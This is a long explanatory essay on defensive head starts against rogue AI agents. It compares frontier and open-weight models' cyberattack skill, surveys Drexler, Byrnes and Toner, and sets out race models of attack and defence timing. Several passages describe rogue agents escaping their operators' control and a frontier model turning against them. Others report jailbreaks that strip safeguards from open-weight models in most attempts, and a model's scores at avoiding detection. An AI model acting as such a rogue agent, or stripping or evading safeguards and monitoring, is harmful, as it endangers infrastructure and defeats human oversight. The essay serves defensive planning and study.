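# How long a defensive head start would need to last to secure the world against rogue AI agents

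## What a defensive head start is and why people plan on one

A defensive head start is the time between when defenders can use an AI capability and when a hostile AI agent has it. Suppose that in January a company's newest model becomes able to find serious flaws in hospital software, and only the company and its partners can use it. By September, someone who wants to shut hospitals down is using an agent with the same skill. The defenders have had eight months to find the flaws, write corrections and install them on machines in thousands of hospitals. If that work takes fourteen months, much of it will be unfinished when the attacks begin. The same comparison applies, with different numbers, to watching for new pathogens or keeping track of the chips that AI runs on.

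A rogue agent is an AI system that pursues goals over many steps against the interests of the people it affects. It may have escaped its operators' control, or someone may have set it loose on purpose. The usual plan is for defenders to use AI services, which do bounded tasks on request, such as translating a page or checking a program for errors, and have no continuing goals of their own. Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time, and their developers mostly keep them on their own servers, where they can monitor use and cut off access. By contrast, anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, and nobody can recall it once it is released. The release of an open-weight model that matches last year's frontier models is therefore the most visible way for a head start to end.

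### Drexler's prepared world

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, the engineer Eric Drexler expected AI research to produce a growing stock of services, including the service of developing new ones. He argued against the picture, then common among people who worried about AI, of a single self-improving agent that humanity would face with nothing comparable on its own side. He gave the example of a machine translation system, which could draw on more knowledge of the world than any person has and still only translate text.

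He claims, with a hedge, that broad services at a superintelligent level, meaning far beyond human performance, "will (or readily could)" come before agents at that level. If they do, he argues, a world that has prepared by putting security services of that quality in place need not be vulnerable to a later takeover. His reasoning relies partly on a definition in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), where a "superpower" is a strategic advantage that at most one agent can hold at a time. If the defenders already have comparable systems and far more resources, a newcomer's intelligence alone gives it no such advantage.

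Drexler sketches the preparation in four steps. First, AI systems play attackers and defenders in simulations until the designers know which defences would block an attack by a wide margin. The conditions favour the attackers, but the defenders have much larger resources. Second, defenders deploy the resulting systems before any dangerous agent exists to oppose them. Third, surveillance of the physical world puts an upper limit on what an untrustworthy actor could do. Fourth, security measures stop the remaining threats. To explore the possible attacks thoroughly in simulation, designers would need to know, at least on paper, nearly every technology that anyone could build.

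Neither of the two chapters that make this case gives a figure, in months or years, for how long the preparation would take or how long it would be before agents arrive. The account is offered as "not a map of a road or a destination", and it leaves aside how powerful actors would come to agree on any of it. By this account, comprehensive services would also include the service of building dangerous agents and would help malicious people, so the technology that creates the head start would also tend to shorten it.

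Four years later, with GPT-4 in use, Drexler reviewed the report. He thought the services picture still fitted, because people mostly used language models for bounded tasks. But he had imagined specialised systems for specialised jobs, and language models turned out to be a general technology that can take on almost any role, including the worst ones. He wrote that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought, and that their development now seemed likely. He expected the main threat to come from people who use AI irresponsibly or maliciously. His review left out the chapters on defence, along with others he considered off topic or too broad to summarise, so he still gave no duration for the head start.

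This revision matters more for the head start than Drexler suggested. If the same model can be a service or an agent, depending on its instructions and the software around it, there is no natural delay between the arrival of AI services and the arrival of AI agents. The head start then has to come from controlling who can use the model, and that control can fail in a day.

### The case against counting on it

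The blogger Scott Alexander raised part of this difficulty in 2019, in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of the report. In his description of the defence, anomaly detectors notice the rogue agent, strategic planners work out how to get rid of it, and military research systems design the weapons. But he doubted that these services would arrive before agents, because training an AI in simulated worlds might produce agents more readily than services. He also expected eventual pressure to build agents, because an agent that acts gets more done than a system that only hands plans to a human.

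Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, took on a more difficult case in 2022, in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, an AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.) Byrnes supposes that some developers do know how to keep their AGIs under control, and he asks whether they can protect everyone else from the AGIs of developers who don't. He is mostly pessimistic, for several reasons:

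- Destruction is easier than protection. An agent that wants to do catastrophic harm can choose its route, a pandemic or a nuclear war for instance, while the defenders have to guard all of them.
- People who keep an AGI under control hold it back. They don't fully trust it, so they limit what it may do and check its plans. An out-of-control AGI works without that brake.
- Responsible defenders obey laws and social norms. The quickest way to stop a reckless project may be to break into its computers, and a law-abiding company won't do that.
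- Defence at the scale of the world needs governments and companies to act together, whereas one careless project is enough to cause the trouble.

A longer head start helps with only some of the defenders' problems. It gives them time to guard more routes and legislatures time to decide what defenders may do. It does little to help defenders trust their own AI, which requires better ways to check AI systems, and it doesn't guarantee cooperation.

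The problem gets worse as the number of AGIs grows. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, assumes that developers have learned to build AGIs that follow their owners' intentions. It argues that, unless someone steps in, the number of AGIs that can improve themselves will probably still keep growing. A defence would then have to hold against each new one. A comment on the post distinguishes taking control of the world for good from keeping any other AGI from doing so for the foreseeable future, which may be much easier. People who plan on a head start need only the second, but they need it for as long as new agents keep coming.

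### From superintelligent guards to adaptation buffers

Later versions of the idea rely less on the defenders' AI and more on society. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) distinguish two ways of lowering risk. The first is to change what AI systems can do or who gets them, for example by training a model to refuse dangerous requests or by keeping its weights private. The second, which they call adaptation, is to assume a capability will spread and reduce the resulting harm. They expect controls on capability to weaken with time, because reproducing an old capability keeps getting cheaper. By one estimate, the computing for GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that.

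Adaptation can act before, during or after an attack. In the case of a power grid, avoidance makes an attack harder or riskier to attempt, for instance through agreements to track and prosecute attackers across borders. Defence keeps the attempt from succeeding, for example by fixing software flaws. Remedy limits the damage once the grid is down, through measures such as backup power for hospitals and rehearsed plans for a restart. Some of these measures can start much sooner than others. A hospital can buy a generator now, but a search for software flaws at superhuman speed cannot begin until an AI model capable of it exists.

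Bernardi and colleagues want developers to widen access to new models in stages, so that society has longer to adapt. They also want governments to encourage defensive use of frontier systems while widely available ones are less capable. They acknowledge that adaptation can be slow. Societies took decades to act against smoking after its effects were widely understood.

The policy researcher Helen Toner named this interval the "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She notes that training the best model gets more expensive every year, but the cost of matching any fixed level of performance falls steeply. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. Keeping a fixed capability away from terrorists permanently would therefore require watching more and more people, with less and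 less success. Society can instead have a limited period in which it knows what bad actors will soon be able to do.

Her buffer can open before the head start does, because it begins with a clear forecast that a capability is coming, which can precede the model itself. It can therefore be lengthened by delaying the capability's spread or by forecasting it sooner. She judged that the buffer for AI that helps novices make known pathogens had already opened when she wrote, because developers' own tests suggested the capability was coming. Much of the work to be done during the buffer, such as stockpiling protective equipment, need not involve AI.

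Toner does not promise that the buffers will be long enough, and she doubts they will be if several new threats arrive within a few years, amid economic and political turmoil. A new technique could also make models that are already public much better at hacking, which would end the buffer without warning. She restricts her argument to misuse by people. She is "much less sanguine" about takeover by AI systems, since humanity has no practice with that problem. Her buffer is a good fit for a rogue agent that somebody builds from an open-weight model and releases, but a poor one for an escaped frontier model.

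Guidance on releasing models has since taken up the race between spread and defence. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that open release can strengthen a society, because defenders who hold the weights can build local protections and respond faster. The net risk falls only if those protections develop and spread faster than open models improve and attackers gain access to them. An open release gives defenders a tool but ends their head start on the same day. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judges efforts at societal resilience so far "uneven and largely untested".

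### A test for being in time

All of these versions come down to one comparison. The buildout time of a defensive measure is the time it needs from its start until it protects well enough. The measure is in time if

buildout time ≤ head start.

The hospitals of the opening example fail, with fourteen months against eight.

A model from a neighbouring problem helps to see what this comparison assumes. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, two philosophers, ask whether the future will contain one superintelligence or several, which they call the polarity problem. In their simplest model one AGI becomes capable first and attacks a second. The outcome depends on three durations: the time A that the attacker needs to develop its attack, the time D that the defender needs to develop its defence, and the lag L by which the defender trails. Both AGIs take equally long to become capable, so that period drops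 out. Counting from the moment the leader is ready, its attack comes at A and the other's defence stands at L + D. The attack succeeds if

A < L + D.

A defender who starts late must therefore be much quicker than the attacker. The two philosophers work through examples in which each duration is uncertain. With an average lag of 60 units of time, an attack time of 6 and a defence time of 3, the attack is almost certain to succeed, even though the defence takes half as long to prepare. With a lag of 15, an attack time of 30 and the same defence time, the attack's chance of success drops to about 0.3 percent.

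A defensive head start is the same race with the roles exchanged. Now the defender leads and the attacker trails by L, so the attack cannot come before L + A, and the defence is ready in time if

D ≤ L + A.

If L is the head start and D is the buildout time, the condition is the simple test with one extra term, the attacker's preparation time. If the head start is eight months, the defence takes ten months to build, and the hostile agent needs three months to prepare its attack, the defence is ready with a month to spare. It still fails the simple test, which assumes the preparation time is zero. That assumption is too strict for a biological weapon, which somebody has to make in a laboratory, but close to right for a software flaw that an agent can exploit within hours. The simple test is the safer default because nobody can count on the preparation time staying long, and better agents will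 probably shorten it.

The model has its own limits for planning a defence. It treats an attack as a single event that either disables the other side permanently or fails, and a defence as either present or absent. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also think that a leading AGI would rarely choose to defend, because a failed attack would leave it about as well off as a successful defence. People trying to protect hospitals have different preferences. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's point about effort in cybersecurity is more useful. If attacker and defender each find one flaw in the same program, the defender's correction helps only if both found the same flaw. The defender gains the advantage once it has found and corrected most or all of the flaws. Buildout time therefore depends heavily on how complete the defence has to be.

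### What the two durations leave open

The length of a head start depends on when it is counted from. It could run from the day a developer's own staff can use a model, or from the day the people who maintain hospital software can. If those people get access in May, they have four months rather than the eight that the developer's staff have. The time available for buildout can also be longer or shorter than the head start. A project that begins six months before the capability exists, based on a forecast, has six months more than the head start, while one that waits three months for a ministry to approve the money has three months less.

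The length of the head start also depends on the opponent. An agent built from public weights arrives when the open models catch up, so the measured lag of those models helps to estimate the date. A thief who copies a frontier model's weights does not have to wait that long. If the frontier model itself turns against its operators, the head start for that model's capabilities may be zero, because the defenders' best tool and the hostile agent are the same system. The agent that arrives in September matches the January model, and a stronger one will follow. A filter that recognises known attacks may not stop the stronger agent, but some defences would still hold. Drexler points to operating systems with mathematically proven security guarantees. A better attacker cannot defeat a correct proof, though it can look for a way in that the proof doesn't cover.

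"Well enough" is the loosest of these terms, because the required coverage varies with the threat. A measure that protects nine hospitals in ten might count as a success against ransom-seeking criminals but a failure against an agent that needs only one way in. Missing the deadline also doesn't necessarily mean disaster. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets up a similar inequality, in which consequential new capabilities are deployed at shorter intervals than society needs to respond to them. According to the paper, this inequality does not establish that safeguards are inadequate, because existing restrictions may already cover the new behaviour and developers may hold a system back until further controls are ready. Similarly, hospitals that went six months without protection would be exposed for that time, but the danger would depend on what other obstacles the agent faced.

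## How far open-weight models trail the frontier in cyberattack skill

People have measured head starts most closely in cyberattack. The best-documented case began on 7 April 2026, when the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find vulnerabilities (software flaws an attacker can use) and build exploits (working methods of using them) largely on its own. Anthropic kept it off general sale but gave access, through a programme called Project Glasswing, to Apple, Google, Microsoft and several other large organisations, and to more than 40 smaller partners. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the aim was for the partners to repair their own code before this model or one like it became widely available.

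On 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that comparable models "have now arrived". Their example was GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, also called Zhipu.

### Counting the months

The two announcements are nearly six months apart, but most defenders had a shorter head start than that. Anthropic had a longer one, because its staff had been using Mythos Preview since February. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), held the weights back for two weeks while selected security partners tried the model. Anyone could therefore download it from about 28 August, a month before Anthropic's researchers wrote about it.

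Anthropic had a head start of at least six months by 28 August, and the Glasswing partners had one of 4.7 months. Defenders outside the programme could pay for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 23 April. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, noted in June that some sceptics thought GPT-5.5 was as good as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. If the sceptics were right, these defenders had a head start of 4.2 months, though GPT-5.5's safeguards may have blocked some of their work. A small software team that could use neither model had no head start, because it got its first tool of this kind on the same day as the attackers.

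Defenders can also lose access during a head start. In June the US government objected to a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards), and Anthropic took Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, offline within hours. According to SecureWorld's *Alert*, the model was unavailable for about two weeks, after which roughly 100 vetted US organisations could use it again. An interruption of that length shortens a 4.7-month head start by about a tenth.

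All of these figures assume that GLM-5.3 matches Mythos Preview. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the model succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts to build an exploit, and Mythos Preview succeeded in 56. Z.ai's own figures, reported by Baptista and Chen of Reuters, compare GLM-5.3 with the newer Mythos 5 and are more mixed. On CyberGym, which tests finding and confirming flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent and Mythos 5 scored 83.8 percent. On ExploitBench, which tests turning known flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent and Mythos 5 scored 78.0 percent.

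Skill at finding flaws had spread even earlier. According to SecureWorld, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June, matches Mythos at this. By that measure, the Glasswing partners had a head start of only ten weeks. The date when open-weight models reached "Mythos-level" therefore depends on which skill is measured. Anthropic isn't a neutral judge of whether a model has reached that level, because it sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's.

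### Measuring a lag

The open-weight lag is the number of months by which the best open-weight model trails the frontier models whose performance it matches. The forum post *How far behind are open models?* sets out a simple way to measure it. Take a benchmark and a score s on it. Let C(s) be the date when a closed model first reached that score, and O(s) the date when an open-weight model first did. The lag at that score is

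L(s) = O(s) − C(s).

For example, OpenAI's closed model o1-preview, released on 12 September 2024, was the first to reach several scores. The open-weight DeepSeek R1 matched them on 20 January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. The post measures the lag this way at scores about five percentage points apart on 17 benchmarks. It drops a comparison if an untested model would probably have reached the score first.

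The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) used a looser version in July 2026. For each open-weight model, it looked for the closed model with the most similar results and compared their release dates. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and two kinds of test.

The first kind consists of 70 narrow tasks, such as exploiting a website or working out what a program does without its source code. Eighteen suit a technical person with little security experience, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner and 8 an expert with at least ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts per task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) per attempt. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which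 were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The second kind is the cyber range, a simulated computer network that the model must attack from start to finish. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. Over ten runs of up to 100 million tokens, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. V4-Pro fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been at the frontier in cyberattack, so V4-Pro trailed the frontier by more than seven months on this range.

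From these results, AISI estimated that open-weight models lag the frontier by 4 to 7 months. It had estimated 6 to 10 months from internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It treats the range results as weaker evidence than the task results because it has fewer ranges than tasks, and because a model may get stuck on a range through poor planning as well as poor hacking. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so they probably look slightly weaker than they are.

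The open-weight models were much cheaper to run. At list prices, 100 million tokens on a range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for V4-Pro. An attacker who accepts a model several months behind the frontier can therefore make many more attempts for the same money.

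### Kimi K3.1 Pro reaches the June frontier

AISI's next measurement came on 8 December. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares a new open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI with Anthropic's best of June. The three ranges were new and had better defences than The Last Ones. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, gives the results:

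- On "Doing Life", a small company network with antivirus software on every machine, the model starts inside and has 23 steps to complete. K3.1 Pro finished in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2.
- On "Doing Life Advanced", the model starts outside with no passwords and a single vulnerable website to aim at. K3.1 Pro finished once in 10 attempts. Mythos 5 got no further than step 21, though the two did about equally well on average.
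- On "Zero Energy", which has no deliberately planted way in, neither model managed a full attack in 12 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models solved it in every run they completed.

Each successful K3.1 Pro run cost about $42. AISI made too few attempts to rule out modest differences between the two models. The ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and AISI didn't test exploit development this time.

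Mythos 5 came out on 9 June and K3.1 Pro went on sale on 23 October, four and a half months later. AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held". This comparison may understate the lag, because Epoch AI described Mythos 5 as only a modest improvement on Mythos Preview in cyber benchmarks. If Mythos Preview would have done about as well on these ranges, K3.1 Pro was matching a model from April, and the lag was six and a half months. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, notes that on the day of release customers could use the model only through Moonshot's servers, with the weights promised by 4 November. Counting to that date adds almost two weeks to the lag.

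### Why the estimates differ

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also estimates the gap, using two indexes that each combine many benchmarks into one score, one for cyber skill and one for general ability. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), estimates the gap for one model in both areas.

| Source | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag in months |
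|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Narrow cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Narrow cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber range | GLM-5.2 | almost 7 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |
| Faisal, on AISI's December tests | New cyber ranges | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4.5 |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General index | Average of the best | 3 |
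| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index | Average of the best | 4 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | 6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | Various | 4–6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | Various | 8–10 |

Part of the spread comes from which skill is tested. In July the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that it completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. Only four publicly released closed models had completed it before, the best of them in six or seven attempts out of ten. On average K3 reached step 17, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models. ExploitBench uses 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. K3 scored 32 percent overall, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24, but it never managed to run code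 of the attacker's choice on the target, which is the most serious outcome. The best closed models did so on 20 of the 41 flaws, on average. K3 had therefore caught up with the frontier if the measure is whether a model can ever finish the range, but it was still far behind in building exploits.

One possible reason is distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers. The Decoder points out that Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for attack methods, so a developer who trained on Claude's answers would collect few examples of them. Kimi K3 could then match Western models on ordinary benchmarks without having learned their exploit skills. The institutes also switched off the US models' safeguards for their tests, which revealed abilities that ordinary customers rarely see. Distillation would fit Epoch AI's finding of a longer lag in cyber skill than in general ability,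 but CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show the opposite pattern, so it can't be the full explanation.

The timing of advances at the frontier probably explains more. GLM-5.2 matched February's closed models in June, a lag of four months. Closed models had made a large jump in April, and an open-weight model that falls short of that jump still counts as matching February's models, however late it comes out. Counting back Epoch AI's 6 to 7 months from GLM-5.3's release in August gives January or February. On this reading, GLM-5.3 had not reached the level of Mythos Preview, contrary to what Fasano and colleagues wrote, and the Glasswing partners' head start lasted about seven months, from the announcement until the weights of K3.1 Pro came out in November. Describing the lag as a steady "about five months" hides how it grows after a jump by the closed models and shrinks when an open-weight model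 reaches the new level.

Public benchmarks also make open-weight models look better than they are, because developers can train on the questions, deliberately or by accident. The lag is nearly twice as long on private benchmarks, though some of that difference may come from private scores being too low. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can lower the score.

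### Looking back and looking forward

All the lags in the table are backward-looking, meaning they give the age of the closed models that an open-weight model matches when it comes out. A defender who has just received a new closed model needs the forward-looking lag, which is the time until an open-weight model matches that model. Both lags equal L(s), but the backward-looking lag is assigned to the date O(s), when an open-weight model closes the gap, and the forward-looking lag to C(s), when the closed model opens it. So nobody can measure today's forward-looking lag until an open-weight model catches up, and an average of backward-looking lags leaves out every gap that is still open.

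Predictions made in the spring of 2026 overestimated how long open-weight models would take to catch up. In April, Nathan Lambert called the usual delay of 6 to 18 months a "total blessing" in his newsletter Interconnects (*Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*). On 22 May, Anthropic researchers published their exploit tests of Mythos Preview in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). According to a Chinese summary, jixiaxue 知识库's *衡量大语言模型开发漏洞利用的能力* (2026), they forecast that models of this level would be widely available within 6 to 12 months. GLM-5.3's weights came out three months later. Even if GLM-5.3 doesn't count, K3.1 Pro's weights came out after about five and a half months.

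AISI warned in July that its estimated lag of 4 to 7 months did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made. By December K3.1 Pro had repeated it, at least on the cyber ranges. Open-weight models have yet to match the level GPT-6 Astra showed on Zero Energy, and AISI expects them to reach the current closed frontier during 2027. A plan based on the past lag would allow 4 to 7 months for this, but AISI's method doesn't guarantee that much time, so a defender who needs to be safe should plan on four months or less.

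### What attackers and defenders gain

When an open-weight model matches a frontier model's skill, attackers gain that skill without the developer's monitoring. Whoever holds the weights can also often train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of attempts, while the same techniques failed against the safeguarded Claude models. Versions of GLM-5.3 without the safeguards were already circulating by the end of September, according to Le Fil IA's *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3, le modèle open-weight de Zhipu* (2026).

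K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported Moonshot's announcement that it had reduced the model's offensive skill, but the model still equalled Mythos 5 on the ranges. The reduction may have affected exploit building, which AISI did not test.

Lambert replied in April that few attackers could afford to run such a model. He guessed that one the size of Mythos might need about a hundred high-end AI chips, costing some $10,000 a day. This argument is much weaker now. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives GLM-5.3's size as 320 billion parameters, a twenty-fifth of the size he assumed. According to Anthropic's account in Le Fil IA, a lighter version built a reliable attack on Chrome for $20.40 at Z.ai's own prices. Running the model privately would cost more, but far less than Lambert's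 figure.

His other argument, that defenders can download the same weights, holds up better. He thought it untenable for the security of the world's infrastructure to depend on one private company's choice of partners. A hospital or a bank can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending its code to anybody. Alongside GLM-5.3, Z.ai released OpenVuln, a service that uses the model to search code for flaws. According to a news article reposted by traeai, the model could be a gift to companies that want a cheaper way to scan. A small team that had access to neither Mythos Preview nor GPT-5.5 can start using such tools for defence only when the open model is released.

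The record since August is ambiguous. By 6 October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it, which Lambert took as evidence against banning open models. But a month is short, and investigators often won't be able to tell which model an attacker used, because a privately run model leaves no records with its developer. The security researcher Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, considers private use the greater danger because criminals could direct teams of hacking agents with no company watching.

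Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that governments can't keep such models from bad actors and should prepare for everyone to have a Mythos 5. Attackers and defenders would then be on equal terms only in searching for flaws. An attacker can use an exploit the day it works, while a defender who finds the same flaw still has to write a patch and get it onto every machine that needs it.

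## How soon one frontier model overtakes the last, and what a pause adds

The lag between frontier and open-weight models gives no protection if the rogue agent is the newest frontier model. Defenders then have only the previous frontier model and whatever they have built with it. Their head start runs from the day they could first use the previous model to the day the new one began running.

That second day comes before the newer model is released, because developers first run a model on their own machines for weeks or months, and an agent can do harm from there.

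### Intervals of weeks and months

Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, 2.5 months after Opus 4.5, as Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview that month, so a hospital security team that started work with Opus 4.6 on its release day had less than a month before a much stronger model was in use. The next two steps took longer. Mythos 5 followed two months after the Glasswing partners got Mythos Preview, and in August OpenAI published preliminary test results for an upcoming model, GPT-6 Astra.

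| Older model | Outside defenders could use it from | Newer model | Running by | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 2.5 months at most |
| Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Mythos Preview | February 2026 | under 1 month |
| Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 (partners only) | Mythos 5 | 9 June 2026 | 2 months at most |
| Mythos 5 | 9 June 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | August 2026 | under 3 months |

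Some of these figures are upper limits, because the newer model was running inside the company before the date shown. But not every new model reaches a new level of capability. Mythos 5 was only modestly better than Mythos Preview at cyber tasks, so one could fairly treat the two as one level. The next level would then be GPT-6 Astra, four to five months after Mythos Preview. That is still no longer than the open-weight lag, which AISI put at four to seven months.

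### How much each model adds

AISI measures a model's skill by its time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they take a human expert. For example, AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 percent of the time at cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that, as of February 2026, the 80 percent horizon of the best models had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated a doubling time of 8 months.

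If the doubling time is T, the horizon grows over t months by the factor

2^(t/T).

If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every 4.7 months (T = 4.7), a model that arrives 2.5 months after its predecessor can handle tasks about 45 percent longer. If the doubling takes 8 months (T = 8), the gain is 24 percent.

Other groups have found similar rates. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, tested models on 291 tasks with the help of ten security professionals. It found that the models' offensive cyber capabilities had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for software engineering, which overlaps with hacking, using data from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models.

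The measure stopped working well in the spring. AISI had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. METR has had the same trouble with software. Cotra, who works there, reports that the 50 percent horizon rose from about 5 hours with Opus 4.5 to about 12 with Opus 4.6. But the 95 percent confidence interval for the second figure runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the true gain could be anywhere from almost nothing to more than tenfold. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the skills used in AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

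Defenders can plan around a steady doubling time, but Mythos Preview arrived earlier than the trend predicted. On Epoch AI's cyber index, the version that Glasswing partners received was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Someone who extended the trend line in March would have expected a model like Mythos Preview in about November, but it arrived in April. A jump like that disrupts a defensive plan more than fast but steady progress does, because defenders haven't yet done the work they scheduled for those seven months.

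Capability can also jump between versions of the same model. AISI first tested an early version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones, the simulated company network, in 3 of 10 attempts and failed on Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial site. A newer version that AISI received later completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10.

### From a weak network to a hardened one

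When AISI published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* in April, Mythos Preview was the only model that had finished The Last Ones, a 32-step network attack. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. The network was small and weakly defended, and Mythos Preview started with access to it, so AISI declined to say whether the model could attack a well-defended system.

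AISI and the security firm SpecterOps built Zero Energy, the range without a planted way in, to test that. The range follows many practices that security experts recommend, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design. It took five months to design, build and secure, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*.

GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, failed every attempt at the AISI range. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, with a median time of 42.6 hours and a median cost of $429. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, about a week before it went on sale. It succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168, and its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools,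 which AISI hadn't seen on its ranges before. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that they had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer."

The conditions favoured the attackers. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the models ran with their cyber safeguards switched off, faced no active defenders, and started with more access than AISI had intended because of a setup error. An ordinary customer wouldn't get these results because the safeguards would be on. A rogue agent would not be held back by safeguards that exist to refuse customers' requests, so switching them off is realistic here, and the absence of defenders matters more.

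Tests by the security company Irregular suggest why. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100 percent on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100 percent on simulated network attacks, up from 94 percent. On avoiding detection, it scored 52 percent, compared with 51 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitoring that could catch the older model may therefore still catch the newer one. Irregular also saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, a more cautious finding than AISI's.

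An attack on a whole network is a chain of steps, so small gains on single tasks can turn failure into success. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and the agent gets one try at each. An agent that succeeds at each step 94 percent of the time completes the attack in 14 percent of attempts, and raising the rate to 99 percent per step raises completion to 72 percent. Real agents can retry a step, but the effect is similar. Defenders who watch a general index would have had little warning, because GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on Epoch AI's index of general capability and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 162 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*).

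Zero Energy is also a small example of buildout time. If it took five months and was ready by 10 November, work must have begun by June, about two months before OpenAI published preliminary results for GPT-6 Astra. The finished network kept GPT-5.6 Sol out, but the two newer models broke in on every run they completed.

### Attacks that began in tests

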